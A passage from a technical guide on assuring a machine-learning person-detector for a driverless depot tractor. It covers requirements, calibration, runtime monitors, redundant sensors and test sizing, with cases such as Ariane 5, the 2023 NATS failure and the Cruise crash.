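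- The component detects a stop sign in its correct location in 95% of frames when the sign is within 80 metres.
- It "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame" where none exists.
- It places signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

Because the first requirement is an average over frames, a component could miss one sign in 20 completely and still comply, provided each sign appears in the same number of frames.

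The second requirement is ambiguous. It may mean that the component must correctly report no sign in more than 99% of frames. At ten frames a second, that would allow a false sign every ten seconds. It could also mean that the component must not report a false sign with more than 99% confidence, in which case it could report one with 98% confidence in every frame. A developer and an assessor could read the requirement differently and both believe the component had passed.

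Hawkins then combines the three requirements into one score, mean average precision, which must be at least 0.90. The score reflects missed, false and misplaced detections together, and he notes that developers must justify why 0.90 satisfies all three requirements. That may be difficult, because fewer false detections can offset more missed ones in the score, but they don't make the missed ones less dangerous on the road.

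For the tractor, it is safer to keep the requirements separate and to count encounters:

- In at least 99,999 of 100,000 encounters, the detector reports the person in one or more of the frames that leave time to stop.
- The test report gives this rate separately for crouching people, dark clothing, people partly hidden by trailers, and each kind of light and weather.
- False detections stop the tractor no more than once in 100 operating hours.
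- The detector places a person within half a metre of their true position, and the controller widens the path by half a metre on each side.
- Each message reaches the controller within 100 milliseconds of the moment when the camera took the image.

The third line is much stricter than it looks. If one false message is enough to stop the tractor, that line allows only one of the 3.6 million messages in that period to be false.

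### Accuracy rules for a sensor that drives insulin doses

US rules for glucose monitors are a rare example of a regulator setting accuracy requirements for readings that another machine may act on. FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) covers sensors that can send readings directly to an automated insulin system, whether or not the sensor's software uses machine learning. In a clinical study, the manufacturer compares the sensor's readings with laboratory measurements of blood taken at the same time. The table gives the minimum share of adults' readings that must fall within each margin of the laboratory result.

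| Monitor reading | Narrow margin | Wide margin |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | Within 15 mg/dL: more than 85% | Within 40 mg/dL: more than 98% |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | Within 15%: more than 70% | Within 40%: more than 99% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | Within 15%: more than 80% | Within 40%: more than 99% |
| Whole range | Within 20%: more than 87% | None |

A simple dosing rule shows why the wide margins are so much stricter. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL and the algorithm aims for 110. The patient's true level is 150. If the sensor reads 15% too high, at 172.5, the algorithm gives 1.25 units and the level falls to about 88, which is lower than intended but not dangerous. If it reads 40% too high, at 210, the algorithm gives two units and the level falls to 50, which is dangerously low. Real algorithms are more cautious, but they too can tolerate many small errors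 and few large ones.

Below 70 mg/dL, the margins are fixed amounts in mg/dL rather than percentages. In that range, 15% of a reading would be about 10 mg/dL or less. A difference that small hardly changes what the algorithm should do, which is to stop giving insulin.

The study must contain no case in which the monitor reads above 180 mg/dL while the matching blood value is below 70. If the true level were 60 and the monitor read 190, the simple rule would give enough insulin to lower the level by 80. The study must also contain no reading below 70 when the blood value is above 180, because the algorithm would then withhold insulin from someone who needs it.

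The rules also limit errors in the direction of change, because a dosing algorithm may predict future glucose levels. No more than 1% of readings may show glucose rising faster than 1 mg/dL per minute when it is actually falling faster than 2 mg/dL per minute, and the same limit applies with the directions reversed. If glucose starts at 100 mg/dL and falls by 2 mg/dL per minute, it reaches 40 after half an hour, but an algorithm using a false rise of 1 mg/dL per minute would predict 130. The algorithm might then add insulin while glucose is falling, even though the starting reading was correct.

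The lower 95% confidence bound, not just the study's average, must exceed each percentage in the table. If 89% of 1,000 independent readings fall within 20%, the bound is about 87.4% and the monitor passes. With the same result from 100 readings, the bound is about 84% and the monitor fails. Readings from one patient tend to share errors, as a camera's frames do, so a manufacturer who treats them as independent will overstate the bound.

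A system may still make banned errors even if testing finds none. If a study finds none in 10,000 independent readings, the true rate could still be 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a sensor that sends a reading every five minutes would make such an error about every 12 days.

The remaining requirements cover problems that an overall average could hide. Performance must be consistent for as long as the patient wears the sensor, so accurate readings in the second week can't make up for inaccurate ones on the first day. Manufacturers must also test how substances such as medicines affect the readings, and show similar accuracy in children or justify the lack of data. Gaps in the data must not prevent a connected device from working as intended, and data transmission must be secure and reliable.

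The FDA has one product code under this regulation for monitors that may feed automated insulin systems, and another for monitors that may send data only to devices with which "the user manually controls actions for therapy decisions". An integrator therefore needs to check a sensor's accuracy and confirm that its stated use includes automatic dosing.

### What each message must contain

Accurate data can still cause an accident if the system receiving it misinterprets it. In June 1996, Europe's Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), two identical units measured the rocket's orientation and movement. Their conventional software came from Ariane 4 and included a routine that served no purpose after lift-off. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, and one value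 in this routine exceeded 32,767, the maximum for its 16-bit format.

The backup unit shut down, and the active unit did the same a fraction of a second later. The active unit then sent a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer processed as flight data. The computer calculated a large correction for a deviation that had not happened and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

A "not flight data" marker would have prevented this misreading but not saved the mission, because neither unit could supply the rocket's orientation anymore. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board recommended that sensors never stop sending their best available data, which makes sense for a rocket because it can't stop in flight. The tractor can stop, so its detector should report when it has no valid result.

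A specification for the tractor's message could contain these fields.

| Field | Content | Misunderstanding it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Result | "Person", "clear" or "cannot tell" | Taking a failed detection for an empty path |
| Position | Metres ahead of the front bumper and to the left or right of the centre line | Using the wrong unit or starting point |
| Capture time | When the camera took the image, on a clock that the controller shares | Treating old information as new |
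| Sequence number | One higher than in the previous message | Overlooking lost or repeated messages |
| Validity | Whether the camera, processor and input checks are free of known faults | Reading diagnostic data as a measurement |
| Version | Model, settings and message format | Relying on tests of a different version |
| Confidence | An upper limit on the chance that the result is wrong, with the method used to calculate it | Treating a raw score as a probability |

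Units need to be stated even when they seem obvious. Some countries measure glucose in millimoles per litre, where a normal level of 5.5 equals 99 mg/dL. An algorithm that expected mg/dL would treat 5.5 as a medical emergency.

The capture time must come from the camera. If the detector instead stamps each message with the time it was sent, and the camera freezes on an image of an empty yard, the controller will receive "clear" messages that look current indefinitely. Even when the system works, its information is slightly old. At 5 metres per second, the tractor travels 1.5 metres during a 300-millisecond delay, so the reported distance to the person is too long by that amount.

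### What a confidence value is worth

Neural networks usually attach a score between 0 and 1 to each object they find, but a score of 0.99 may not mean a 99% chance of being right. A detector's scores are calibrated if they match how often it is right, so that 99% of the detections it scores at 0.99 are correct. If 50 out of 1,000 such detections are wrong, the detector is overconfident, because it is wrong five times as often as its scores imply.

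Good overall calibration, like good average accuracy, can hide poor performance in particular conditions. Suppose a detector assigns 95% confidence to 1,000 messages and 950 are correct, so it is perfectly calibrated at that confidence level. It sent 900 of the messages in daylight, with 891 correct, and 100 at dusk, with only 59 correct. A controller that relies on the 95% figure allows for a 5% error rate, but 41% of the dusk messages are wrong.

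The tractor's object detector gives a score to each person it finds, so a person it misses has no score. The specification must therefore also require a confidence value for the statement "the path is clear", which developers have to calculate and test separately.

An uncertainty wrapper is software around a model that estimates how likely the model's current output is to be wrong. It treats the model as a black box and bases its estimate on conditions such as rain, darkness and dirt on the lens. A decision tree divides situations into groups with similar error rates. Developers then measure each group's error rate on data not used to build the tree, and add a margin because the sample is limited. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) calls an estimate dependable if it is a justified upper bound at a stated confidence level. A second part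 of the wrapper can check whether the model is being used outside its intended scope, for instance by checking whether the vehicle is in the country whose signs the model was trained on.

In the traffic-sign experiment, Groß and colleagues extended the wrapper to whole series of images, basing its error estimates partly on how many earlier images had produced the same answer as the current image. The wrapper gave its lowest estimate, a 0.72% chance of error at 99.9% confidence, in 65.9% of cases. Multiplying the error estimates of successive images instead gave highly overconfident results because the errors were not independent. Using the highest single estimate was safe but overly cautious.

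A 0.72% chance of error is about one in 140, which shows how hard it is to reach the tractor's target this way. To claim 0.72% at 99.9% confidence, developers need at least 956 independent, error-free samples in the group. To claim one in 100,000, they would need about 690,000. The team took the experiment's calibration data from only 392 series of photographs and reused each series with 28 sets of simulated conditions, so the samples were not fully independent. The team also left out the scope check and kept all test images within the intended scope, so the experiment did not test unfamiliar conditions.

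Conformal prediction is a statistical method that gives a range or a set of possible answers instead of one answer. Suppose the detector estimates the distance to a person. Developers compare its estimates with the true distances for 99 people and sort the errors by size. If the 95th smallest error is 0.8 metres, they report every new distance as the estimate plus or minus 0.8 metres. This range will contain the true distance at least 95% of the time, whatever pattern the errors follow. This holds even for a poor detector, although its range will be wider.

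The guarantee requires the new case and the calibration cases to be exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same source and that their order carries no information. The 95% is an average over many cases and many possible calibration samples, so the range for the person now in front of the tractor may not have a 95% chance of being right. If 5% of people crouch, the guarantee could still hold with ranges that are wrong for all of them and right for everyone else. Developers can calibrate separately for crouching people, but this requires enough examples and a detector that can recognise in operation that a person is crouching.

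The guarantee no longer holds when conditions change. If the developers calibrated the method in summer and the depot runs the tractor in snow, the method will still produce ranges, but nobody will know how often they contain the true value. Variants of the method can correct for some changes if developers know how the new conditions differ.

Counting successive frames as separate cases also breaks the assumption, because several frames can show the same person. Very small error rates also require a lot of data. A useful range with a guaranteed error rate of one in 100,000 needs at least 99,999 calibration cases. For the tractor, conformal prediction can therefore help set the margin around a detected person, but it cannot show that the detector misses few enough people.

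### Assumptions that the supplier and integrator exchange

The detector's supplier usually knows little about the tractor's brakes, and the integrator, who builds the detector into the tractor, knows little about the training data. Each relies on facts that only the other can confirm. The supplier needs facts about the tractor because the error limits depend on them. The supplier's safety claim also holds only under certain conditions, called assumptions of use, which the integrator must ensure are met.

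On Ariane, the partners agreed on such an assumption, but the reasoning was hard to find in the documents. Engineers had identified seven variables that might overflow and protected four. They left the other three unprotected because they believed the values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The partners also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody compared the limit with the new flight path. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board concluded that a declaration of operating limits should be mandatory for every mission-critical device, and that engineers should check the software's hidden assumptions against those limits.

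Similarly, ISO/PAS 8800 requires AI developers to tell those responsible for the whole vehicle where the component does not meet its safety requirements, and in which conditions. In the stop-sign example, Hawkins shows that the chosen model reached the required score only up to a certain density of simulated haze. The vehicle was to drive in the UK, but the training images came from German roads and a different camera. The developers removed signs that the UK does not use and argued that the two cameras were comparable. An integrator who later fits another camera needs to know about this argument.

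For the tractor, the two companies could agree on a list like this one.

| Assumption | Who states it | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The camera is the tested model, at the tested height and angle | Supplier | A workshop fits a replacement lower down |
| Light and weather stay within the tested range | Supplier | The depot extends its hours into the evening |
| Nobody crouches in the tractor's path, because the detector often misses crouching people | Supplier | A mechanic repairs a trailer on the roadway |
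| The tractor drives no faster than 5 metres per second and stops within 7.5 metres | Integrator | The depot buys heavier trailers |
| The controller brakes after a single detection | Integrator | An update makes it wait for two |
| A person enters the path no more than once in 100 hours | Integrator | The depot opens a new footpath |

Each listed assumption needs a named person to check it and a rule for what happens when it no longer holds. The integrator can also reject an assumption. If the depot cannot keep crouching mechanics off the roadway, the supplier must improve the detector or the integrator must add another safeguard.

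The supplier has to know about changes to the tractor because they can make the detector miss more people even when nobody has changed the detector. For example, if heavier trailers lengthen the braking distance by one metre, the tractor reaches the last point for braking 0.2 seconds sooner, and the detector has three frames instead of five in which to detect a person. Even if errors in different frames are independent, it then misses one person in 1,000 instead of one in 100,000.

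## Design the chain so that a wrong output does no harm

A detector that misses only one encounter in 100,000 would be hard to build and even harder to verify. The depot can instead design the rest of the chain so that most of the detector's errors cause at most a needless stop. ISO/IEC's report on AI and functional safety describes several architectures for this, which designers can use alone or together. A monitor can switch to conventional software when something goes wrong, fixed limits can restrict what the machine does, or several channels can do the same job so that a single failure causes no harm. Each architecture catches only some of the errors that the attendant used to catch, and each can fail in its own way.

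### Checking what goes in and what comes out

A monitor checks inputs, outputs or internal states while the system runs and can trigger a protective action. On the tractor, an input monitor would compare new camera images with those used to train and test the detector. If an image is too different, nobody knows how the detector will respond, so the monitor would slow or stop the tractor.

A fixed limit on the input, such as a minimum brightness, detects a covered lens. ISO/IEC considers simple limits unlikely to reveal gaps in the training data, especially when the input has many dimensions, as an image does. A worker carrying a sheet of plywood may look like nobody in the training images, although every pixel has an ordinary value. Statistical anomaly detection can find more of these cases, but tiny changes that resemble random noise can make a deep network misclassify an image and are difficult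 to screen for reliably.

An output monitor checks the detector's results against a known boundary or a second model. For example, a person six metres ahead in one message can't have left the yard 100 milliseconds later, so the controller should keep braking if the detector then reports a clear path. This check also works on familiar images, where an input monitor would find nothing unusual. But it catches an error only if the wrong result breaks a rule. "Clear" is the correct result in nearly every message the tractor's detector sends, so it looks plausible even when someone is crouching in the path. If the light is good, neither monitor will detect a person the detector never reports.

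Monitors are better suited to replacing the attendant's watch for fog, though even there a moderate rate of missed alarms can use up the whole safety allowance. Suppose the yard is foggy for one operating hour in 100, the monitor overlooks the fog one time in ten, and the detector misses one person in ten in fog. With one encounter per 100 hours and no other safeguard, unnoticed fog alone would cause collisions at a rate of:

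1/100 encounters per hour × 1/100 foggy × 1/10 unnoticed × 1/10 missed = 1/1,000,000 per hour

This is ten times the tolerable rate for all causes combined. To stay within the limit, the monitor could miss at most one foggy hour in 100, and missing that many would leave no allowance for other causes.

ISO/IEC advises developers to consider how different monitors perform in benchmarks, but gives no detection rates, so the depot will have to measure how well its own monitor detects fog at the site. It also has to count false alarms, which quickly add up at ten images a second. Because fog lasts for minutes, the monitor can filter out isolated errors by waiting to raise an alarm until it has rejected most of the images in a ten-second period, but it can't wait that long when someone steps out from between two trailers.

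Developers can also train a monitor. In one arrangement that ISO/IEC describes, a simpler network learns from the main model's outputs and from labelled data to estimate how reliable a result is. The engineers need to justify how independent the monitor is from the main model. If neither was trained on images of crouching people, the monitor may accept results it should reject.

### Limiting what the tractor may do

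Engineers can leave the detector's output unchanged and restrict what the consuming system does with it. In what ISO/IEC calls a safety cage, a conventional function calculates an acceptable range for the current situation and cuts off any command outside it. The tractor might have a top speed, a mapped area it can't leave and a ban on reversing near the workshop. These limits work whatever the reason for a wrong command, so engineers don't have to anticipate the error.

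The cage doesn't block wrong commands that fall within its limits. Driving straight ahead at 5 metres per second is normal for the tractor and could kill someone in its path. Engineers can tighten the limits, but ISO/IEC warns that a tightly limited learned component ends up behaving like the limiter, which removes the reason for using machine learning.

A tighter limit on the tractor's speed gives the detector more time to find a person but makes trips longer. If the tractor's stopping distance of 7.5 metres includes a half-second delay before it brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared, then at a walking pace of 1.5 metres per second it would stop within 1.2 metres. When a person steps out 10 metres ahead, the detector would have about 58 frames in which to find them instead of five, and the person would have almost six seconds to step aside before the tractor must brake. But a 600-metre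 trip would take nearly seven minutes instead of two. The extra frames also don't help someone the detector misses in every frame, so that person depends on noticing the tractor.

### Keeping the tractor where it can still stop

A fixed limit on commands suits a machine that responds at once. A moving tractor keeps rolling after a stop command, so a speed that is safe with 20 metres of clear road is dangerous with five. Barrier functions deal with this by calculating how much room the machine still has. For a tractor at speed v, with a stationary obstacle at distance d, the margin in metres is:

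margin = d − 0.5v − v²/5

The second term is the distance covered during the half-second delay, and the third is the braking distance. The tractor can still stop in time while the margin is zero or more. The controller may issue any command that keeps the margin at or above zero.

A common version of the rule also limits how quickly the margin may shrink, in proportion to the margin that remains. For example, the rule might allow a loss of 5 metres per second when the margin is 5 metres, but only 1 metre per second when it is 1 metre. A tractor approaching a parked trailer at a steady 5 metres per second loses margin at that same rate, so it must begin to slow down when the margin reaches 5 metres, which is 12.5 metres from the trailer. It then slows gradually and never reaches the point where only an emergency stop would help.

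The same formula can replace the attendant's unwritten habit of slowing down at blind corners. The engineers treat the edge of the visible area as an obstacle, because somebody could step out from behind it. If the tractor can confirm only 3.3 metres of clear ground, the formula limits its speed to 3 metres per second.

This guarantee depends on the accuracy of its inputs. On wet ground that halves the braking force, the tractor needs 12.5 metres to stop from full speed, so if the calculated margin is zero, it will overshoot by five metres. A person walking towards the tractor at 1.5 metres per second covers another 3.75 metres while it stops. If the distance d comes from the learned detector and the detector misses a person, the formula treats the road as clear and permits full speed. A barrier function therefore can't correct a missed detection unless another sensor measures the distance.

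### Handing over to a simpler controller

ISO/IEC notes that the regions defined by barrier functions are usually conservative, and that these functions don't actively steer a machine back towards safety. Designers therefore also use them to trigger a handover to a conventional controller. This is a form of runtime assurance, in which checks during operation make up for what engineers could not prove beforehand. In its best-known version, the Simplex architecture, an unverified controller runs the machine until a monitor detects that this is no longer acceptable, and then a simpler, verified controller takes over.

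The monitor can use reachability analysis to decide when to hand control from the learned controller to a simpler, safe one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this analysis as calculating the machine's future behaviour quickly enough to use while it moves. The paper also requires that the safe controller can maintain or restore safety once the monitor stops relying on the learned controller. The tractor's safe controller could ignore the camera, use a laser scanner and drive slowly to the nearest parking bay.

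Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, set out three claims that engineers must support if safety depends on such a handover:

- The monitor detects that the system has left its defined bounds and hands over before the system becomes unsafe.
- The older controller can avoid an unsafe state from the moment it takes control.
- Neither the AI nor the monitor can make the older controller fail.

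The second claim is easy to overlook, because an older controller's record comes from situations that its own actions created. A controller that has always driven at walking pace may never have handled a fully loaded tractor at 5 metres per second. The third claim rules out, for example, a shared processor that the detector can overload.

The first claim depends on how quickly the system changes state. Fog thickens over minutes, which leaves plenty of time to hand over. In the tractor's shortest encounter, braking must start within half a second of the person appearing, and the monitor receives no sign that anything is wrong. Winther and Fredriksen prefer a design in which an independent safety function stays in place whatever the AI does. AI errors then mostly trigger that function unnecessarily, which they treat as a reliability problem rather than a safety problem.

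This approach treats the AI as a black box, so in principle the AI may even continue to learn in operation. However, the monitor limits what the AI can contribute. If a learned controller finds a better manoeuvre that the monitor's rules don't classify as safe, the system discards it.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar limit in Simplex designs. The unverified controller may operate only where engineers have certified that the backup can recover, so a cautious certificate leaves it little room. Safety filters, which correct commands continuously, can instead cause rapid switching back and forth (chattering). The team worked with path-following mobile robots and enlarged the permitted area by choosing among several backup controllers to suit the circumstances. The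 control system stayed safe when the team deliberately introduced faults. However, path following is a simpler problem than finding people, because the controller can measure how far the robot has strayed from the path.

### Adding a laser scanner

The attendant's rescues need a replacement that doesn't wait for the detector to look unreliable, such as a laser scanner that can stop the tractor by itself. Suppose the engineers can show that the detector misses a person in one encounter in 100 and the scanner in one in 1,000. If their failures are independent, the chance that both miss the same person is:

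1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1/100,000

This exactly meets the target. Suppose that 5% of the scanner's failures have a cause that also makes the detector fail, such as fog or a stack of pallets that hides a person from both. These shared failures can't be more frequent than all the scanner's failures, so the calculation applies the 5% to the smaller of the two probabilities.

Shared failures: 5% × 1/1,000 = 5 in 100,000

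Separate failures: 95% × 1/1,000 × 1/100 ≈ 1 in 100,000

Together, the two channels fail in about 6 of every 100,000 encounters, six times the target. The 5% is invented for this example, and a real figure would be hard to find. In *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, Zeller modelled a small Siemens rover that combined a camera-based pedestrian detector with ultrasonic distance sensors. His fault trees could show which combinations of weaknesses would cause a collision, but in 2023 he knew of no method for assigning probabilities to the weaknesses of the learned part.

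The table shows what happens when the depot improves one thing at a time.

| Design | Encounters in which both channels fail | Collisions per ten million hours |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent failures | 1 in 100,000 | 1 |
| 5% of scanner failures shared | 6 in 100,000 | 6 |
| 5% shared, detector ten times better | 5 in 100,000 | 5 |
| 5% shared, scanner ten times better | 0.6 in 100,000 | 0.6 |
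| 5% shared, encounters ten times rarer | 6 in 100,000 | 0.6 |

Improving the detector hardly helps, because most of the remaining collisions come from causes that make both channels fail. Reducing the shared portion from 5% to 1% isn't enough either, since it leaves about 2 failures in 100,000. Only the last two changes bring the tractor's collision rate below the tolerable limit of one in ten million hours.

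The better scanner works only if it also removes shared failures. A new model with more reliable electronics may still fail in the same fog, and then 5 failures in 100,000 remain however rarely the electronics fail. Keeping people out avoids this problem, because a fence with locked gates reduces every kind of collision. But the few people who still enter may be harder to detect than those who used to walk through. If they are mostly mechanics crouching beside trailers, the engineers need to measure the failure rates again before relying on the last row.

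This calculation assumes that either channel can stop the tractor alone, so the tractor makes nearly all the false stops of both. If the engineers require both channels to agree before braking, false stops become rare, but the tractor fails to stop for a person whenever either channel misses them. That happens in about 11 of every 1,000 encounters, which is worse than using the scanner alone. Both channels also rely on the same brakes, so a second sensor doesn't help if the brakes fail.

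The detector still matters to the safety case even if the scanner works as promised. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026), a draft paper, describes the main attraction of runtime assurance as separation, meaning that the safety case attaches to the checking function and developers can retrain or replace the learned part without repeating the argument. The draft argues that nobody has stated precisely when this holds, and that a widely used way of certifying such systems breaks the necessary conditions. In the tractor example, if a retrained detector misses one person in ten instead of one in 100, the joint failure rate rises from 6 to about 14 in 100,000, even though the scanner is unchanged. The depot could replace the detector without repeating the safety argument only if the scanner met the whole target alone.

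### Two copies of the same program

A second learned detector can be used instead of the scanner, but it needs to miss different people from the first. Two networks trained on the same images might differ in their ordinary errors and still both miss anyone in a posture that those images lack. ISO/IEC recommends combining redundancy with diversity, for instance by having separate teams build the models, with different training data, labelling rules, sensors or hardware. Engineers can use simulation to look for failures that the detectors share.

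A second copy of the same software will repeat the first one's design errors. *GURU* (2026) cites work by Liu and Ma on digital controls in nuclear plants, where software faults shared by all identical copies are the main common-cause concern and design diversity is the established defence. The paper gives this as background to its own system for supervising learned agents.

Such a backup failed completely in UK air traffic control on 28 August 2023. The software was conventional, but it processed flight plans automatically for another system to use. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces the failure to a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris, which included the code DVL for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. When the software searched for the point where the flight would leave UK airspace, it matched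 DVL to Deauville in France, which has the same code. The flight therefore appeared to leave UK airspace before entering it.

The primary system detected that this was impossible and disconnected itself, as its designers intended, to keep wrong data from reaching controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan and disconnected itself too. Both had stopped within about 20 seconds of the plan's arrival. The two systems had separate rooms, power supplies and data feeds, but ran the same software on the same kind of hardware. NATS, which runs the service, and its supplier explained that the backup was mainly there for hardware and connection failures.

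Once the primary had failed on this plan, the backup was certain to fail too. The system had processed more than 15 million plans since 2018, according to NATS. An analyst who took one in 15 million as each copy's failure rate, and treated the failures as independent, would have predicted a joint failure once in 225 trillion plans. Restarting didn't help, because the plan stayed at the front of the queue and shut the system down again at every reconnection. Engineers called the supplier only after more than four hours. The supplier estimates that it then found the solution within 30 minutes.

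NATS argued that shutting down was the safest choice, rather than setting the plan aside and carrying on, because the software could not determine whether one plan or many were affected. But the supplier agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have prevented the backup from receiving an input that had just stopped the primary. Similarly, if an image crashes the detector in the yard, restarting an identical copy on that image gives no protection, but a scanner that never processes the image can still stop the tractor.

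### When the safe state is not safe

All these safeguards end by putting the machine into a state assumed to be safe, and choosing the wrong state can cause the harm they were meant to prevent. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but hit her too, and stopped with her underneath. Less than a tenth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

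Exponent, an engineering consultancy hired by Cruise, analysed the crash (Cruise, 2024). A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, while a side impact triggered a less drastic response, stopping in the outermost lane. Just before the collision, the laser sensors could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, and the tracking data placed her beside the car, so the software classified the collision as a side impact. The car was already in the outermost lane, but a mislabelled lane edge on its map made the software reject that position and look for another.

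Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. The software treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a person, so its trouble recognising the woman as a pedestrian did not affect what it did after the collision. The damage occurred because a second automated function used a wrong position to choose a manoeuvre. The car finally stopped when a basic check found that one wheel's rotation no longer matched the others, which put the car into a degraded state, although nothing in the software had identified a person underneath.

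Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, objects to the industry's name for the state the car was trying to reach, a "minimal risk condition", because the term means a stable stop, which doesn't guarantee minimal risk. He argues that the car should have waited briefly for remote staff, who connected within five seconds of the impact but found it already pulling over. He is right that a short wait is usually the smaller risk after a collision, because nobody knows where the injured person is until someone has looked. The case for pulling over is that a car stopped in traffic can cause other crashes, and the public had criticised Cruise for stranded taxis that blocked streets.

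The tractor needs a similar distinction. After any contact, or if its wheels meet unexpected resistance, it should hold its brakes until somebody has checked around and underneath it. If it has only lost its camera, standing still may create a new hazard, for example by blocking the depot's fire lane. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that runtime filters mostly check for immediate dangers such as collisions, not whether an accepted command leaves the rest of the mission achievable. Designers therefore have to decide separately where the tractor may stop.

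### What it costs to keep going

A machine that can't simply stop when a fault occurs needs enough working equipment to continue. Cruise's cars had five degraded states. With a minor fault, a car could finish its shift. In the third state, it could still pull over by itself. In the fourth, it needed a secondary driving system to slow down gradually and avoid places such as junctions. In the fifth, the primary system no longer worked, and the car stopped quickly in its lane. A manufacturer has to duplicate more of the driving system if the car must still be able to drive somewhere after more serious faults.

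The depot can limit this cost by keeping going only briefly. Suppose the camera fails once in 1,000 hours and the tractor then spends ten minutes creeping to a bay on the scanner alone. Even if creeping slowly brings no benefit, the added collision rate is:

1/1,000 × 1/6 × 1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1/600,000,000 per hour

This is less than 2% of the tolerable rate. If the depot let the tractor work all day without its camera, the rate during those hours would be one collision per 100,000 hours, 100 times the tolerable rate. The scanner alone is therefore good enough for the drive to the bay, provided that whatever disabled the camera has not also affected the scanner, but it is not good enough for the rest of the shift.

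In the air traffic control failure, people kept the service running. Controllers had stored flight data for the next four hours, and staff could enter changes by hand. But staff could process only about 60 plans an hour this way, compared with a typical 800 in busy periods, so the authorities had to hold aircraft on the ground. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA)'s review panel found no reports of safety incidents resulting directly from the failure. The CAA estimated that the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, and the panel put the likely total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

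NATS calculated that about 200 extra staff, at £10.75 million a year, could maintain 80% of the automated capacity during the busiest seven months. Over the system's five years in service, that would have cost roughly £54 million, less than the one failure did. But one failure in five years is a poor guide to how often failures will occur, and NATS warned that so much manual typing would introduce an unacceptable number of errors. The panel accepted that full manual cover was not justified, but asked NATS to look for smaller improvements. It also asked for a review of which systems use diverse software. NATS already uses such software in its most safety-critical systems, including radar and radio, and said the main obstacle elsewhere is the cost of developing, integrating and assuring it.

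### What replaces the attendant

The scanner and the fence can replace the attendant's rescues and some of the routine precautions, but they can't generally replace the attendant's understanding of the scene. A scanner mounted low on the tractor may detect boots beneath a trailer, but the tractor can't use a fixed rule to predict that the person wearing them is about to step out unless an engineer anticipated that case. The depot still needs a person to inspect the tractor after a collision. The table covers the six functions from the attendant's inventory and this inspection.

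| What the attendant did | Technical replacement | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Took over when the detector missed somebody | A laser scanner that can brake alone, and a fence that makes encounters rarer | Causes that defeat both the camera and the scanner |
| Used context to anticipate danger | **None in general**; slowing near trailers and blind corners covers cases that engineers foresaw | A slipping load, or anything else nobody listed |
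| Spotted implausible outputs | An output monitor, and a comparison between detector and scanner | Wrong results that look normal, or that both channels share |
| Noticed fog and cleaned the lens | An input monitor that sends the tractor to a bay, and a lens washer | Conditions that the monitor fails to recognise |
| Delayed or softened an action | No driving at shift change, a speed limit, and a barrier function for blind corners | Crowds at unexpected times, and surfaces more slippery than assumed |
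| Reported near misses | An automatic record of every stop that the scanner triggered and the detector did not | People whom neither channel detected |
| Checked around the tractor after a collision | **None**; the tractor holds its brakes until somebody arrives | Injuries that get worse during the wait |

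## Test the whole chain as well as the model

The replacements for the attendant depend on failure rates that the depot has so far only assumed. Developers usually measure a detector by running it on a fixed dataset of thousands of labelled images and counting the errors. This is cheap and repeatable, but the detector's output has no effect on the images. In the yard, the tractor acts on each output, which changes the next image.

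### How braking can hide a person

Suppose the tractor's nose dips whenever the brakes come on, which tilts the camera down and cuts people's heads out of the picture. With the camera level, the detector finds a person in nine frames out of ten, but with the camera tilted it finds them in only five. The developers recorded all their test images at a steady speed, so their report gives 90%. Suppose also that the brake controller releases the brakes whenever a message reports a clear path. This creates a loop:

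person found → brakes on → camera tilts → person lost → brakes off → camera level → person found

Let b be the share of frames after which the tractor brakes. It brakes after 90% of level frames and 50% of tilted ones, so over many frames:

b = 0.9 × (1 − b) + 0.5 × b, which gives b = 0.9/1.4 ≈ 0.64

| Assumption | Share of time braking | Distance to stop from 5 metres per second |
|---|---|---|
| The detector always finds the person | 100% | 7.5 metres |
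| It performs as it did on the dataset | 90% | 8.1 metres |
| Braking affects the camera | 64% | 10.3 metres |

If the person is 10 metres ahead, the dataset result predicts a safe stop, but the tractor hits them. The figures are only illustrative, because real brakes can't switch on and off ten times a second. A simple rule that holds the brakes on after the first detection would break the loop, but the developers could not have learned from their dataset that they needed it, because none of its images depended on the brakes.

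### How many encounters a test needs

The engineers can avoid this problem by testing whole encounters, with the tractor driving towards a dummy and braking by itself. The calculation that required 29 staged misses for the attendant works for any failure rate p. For 95% confidence, the chance of n independent encounters without a failure may be at most 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

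The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p.

| Claim to support | Encounters without a failure | Operating hours if people enter the path once in 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Fails at most once in 100 | 300 | 30,000 |
| Once in 1,000 | 3,000 | 300,000 |
| Once in 10,000 (detector with an attendant) | 30,000 | 3 million |
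| Once in 100,000 (everything that protects people without an attendant) | 300,000 | 30 million |

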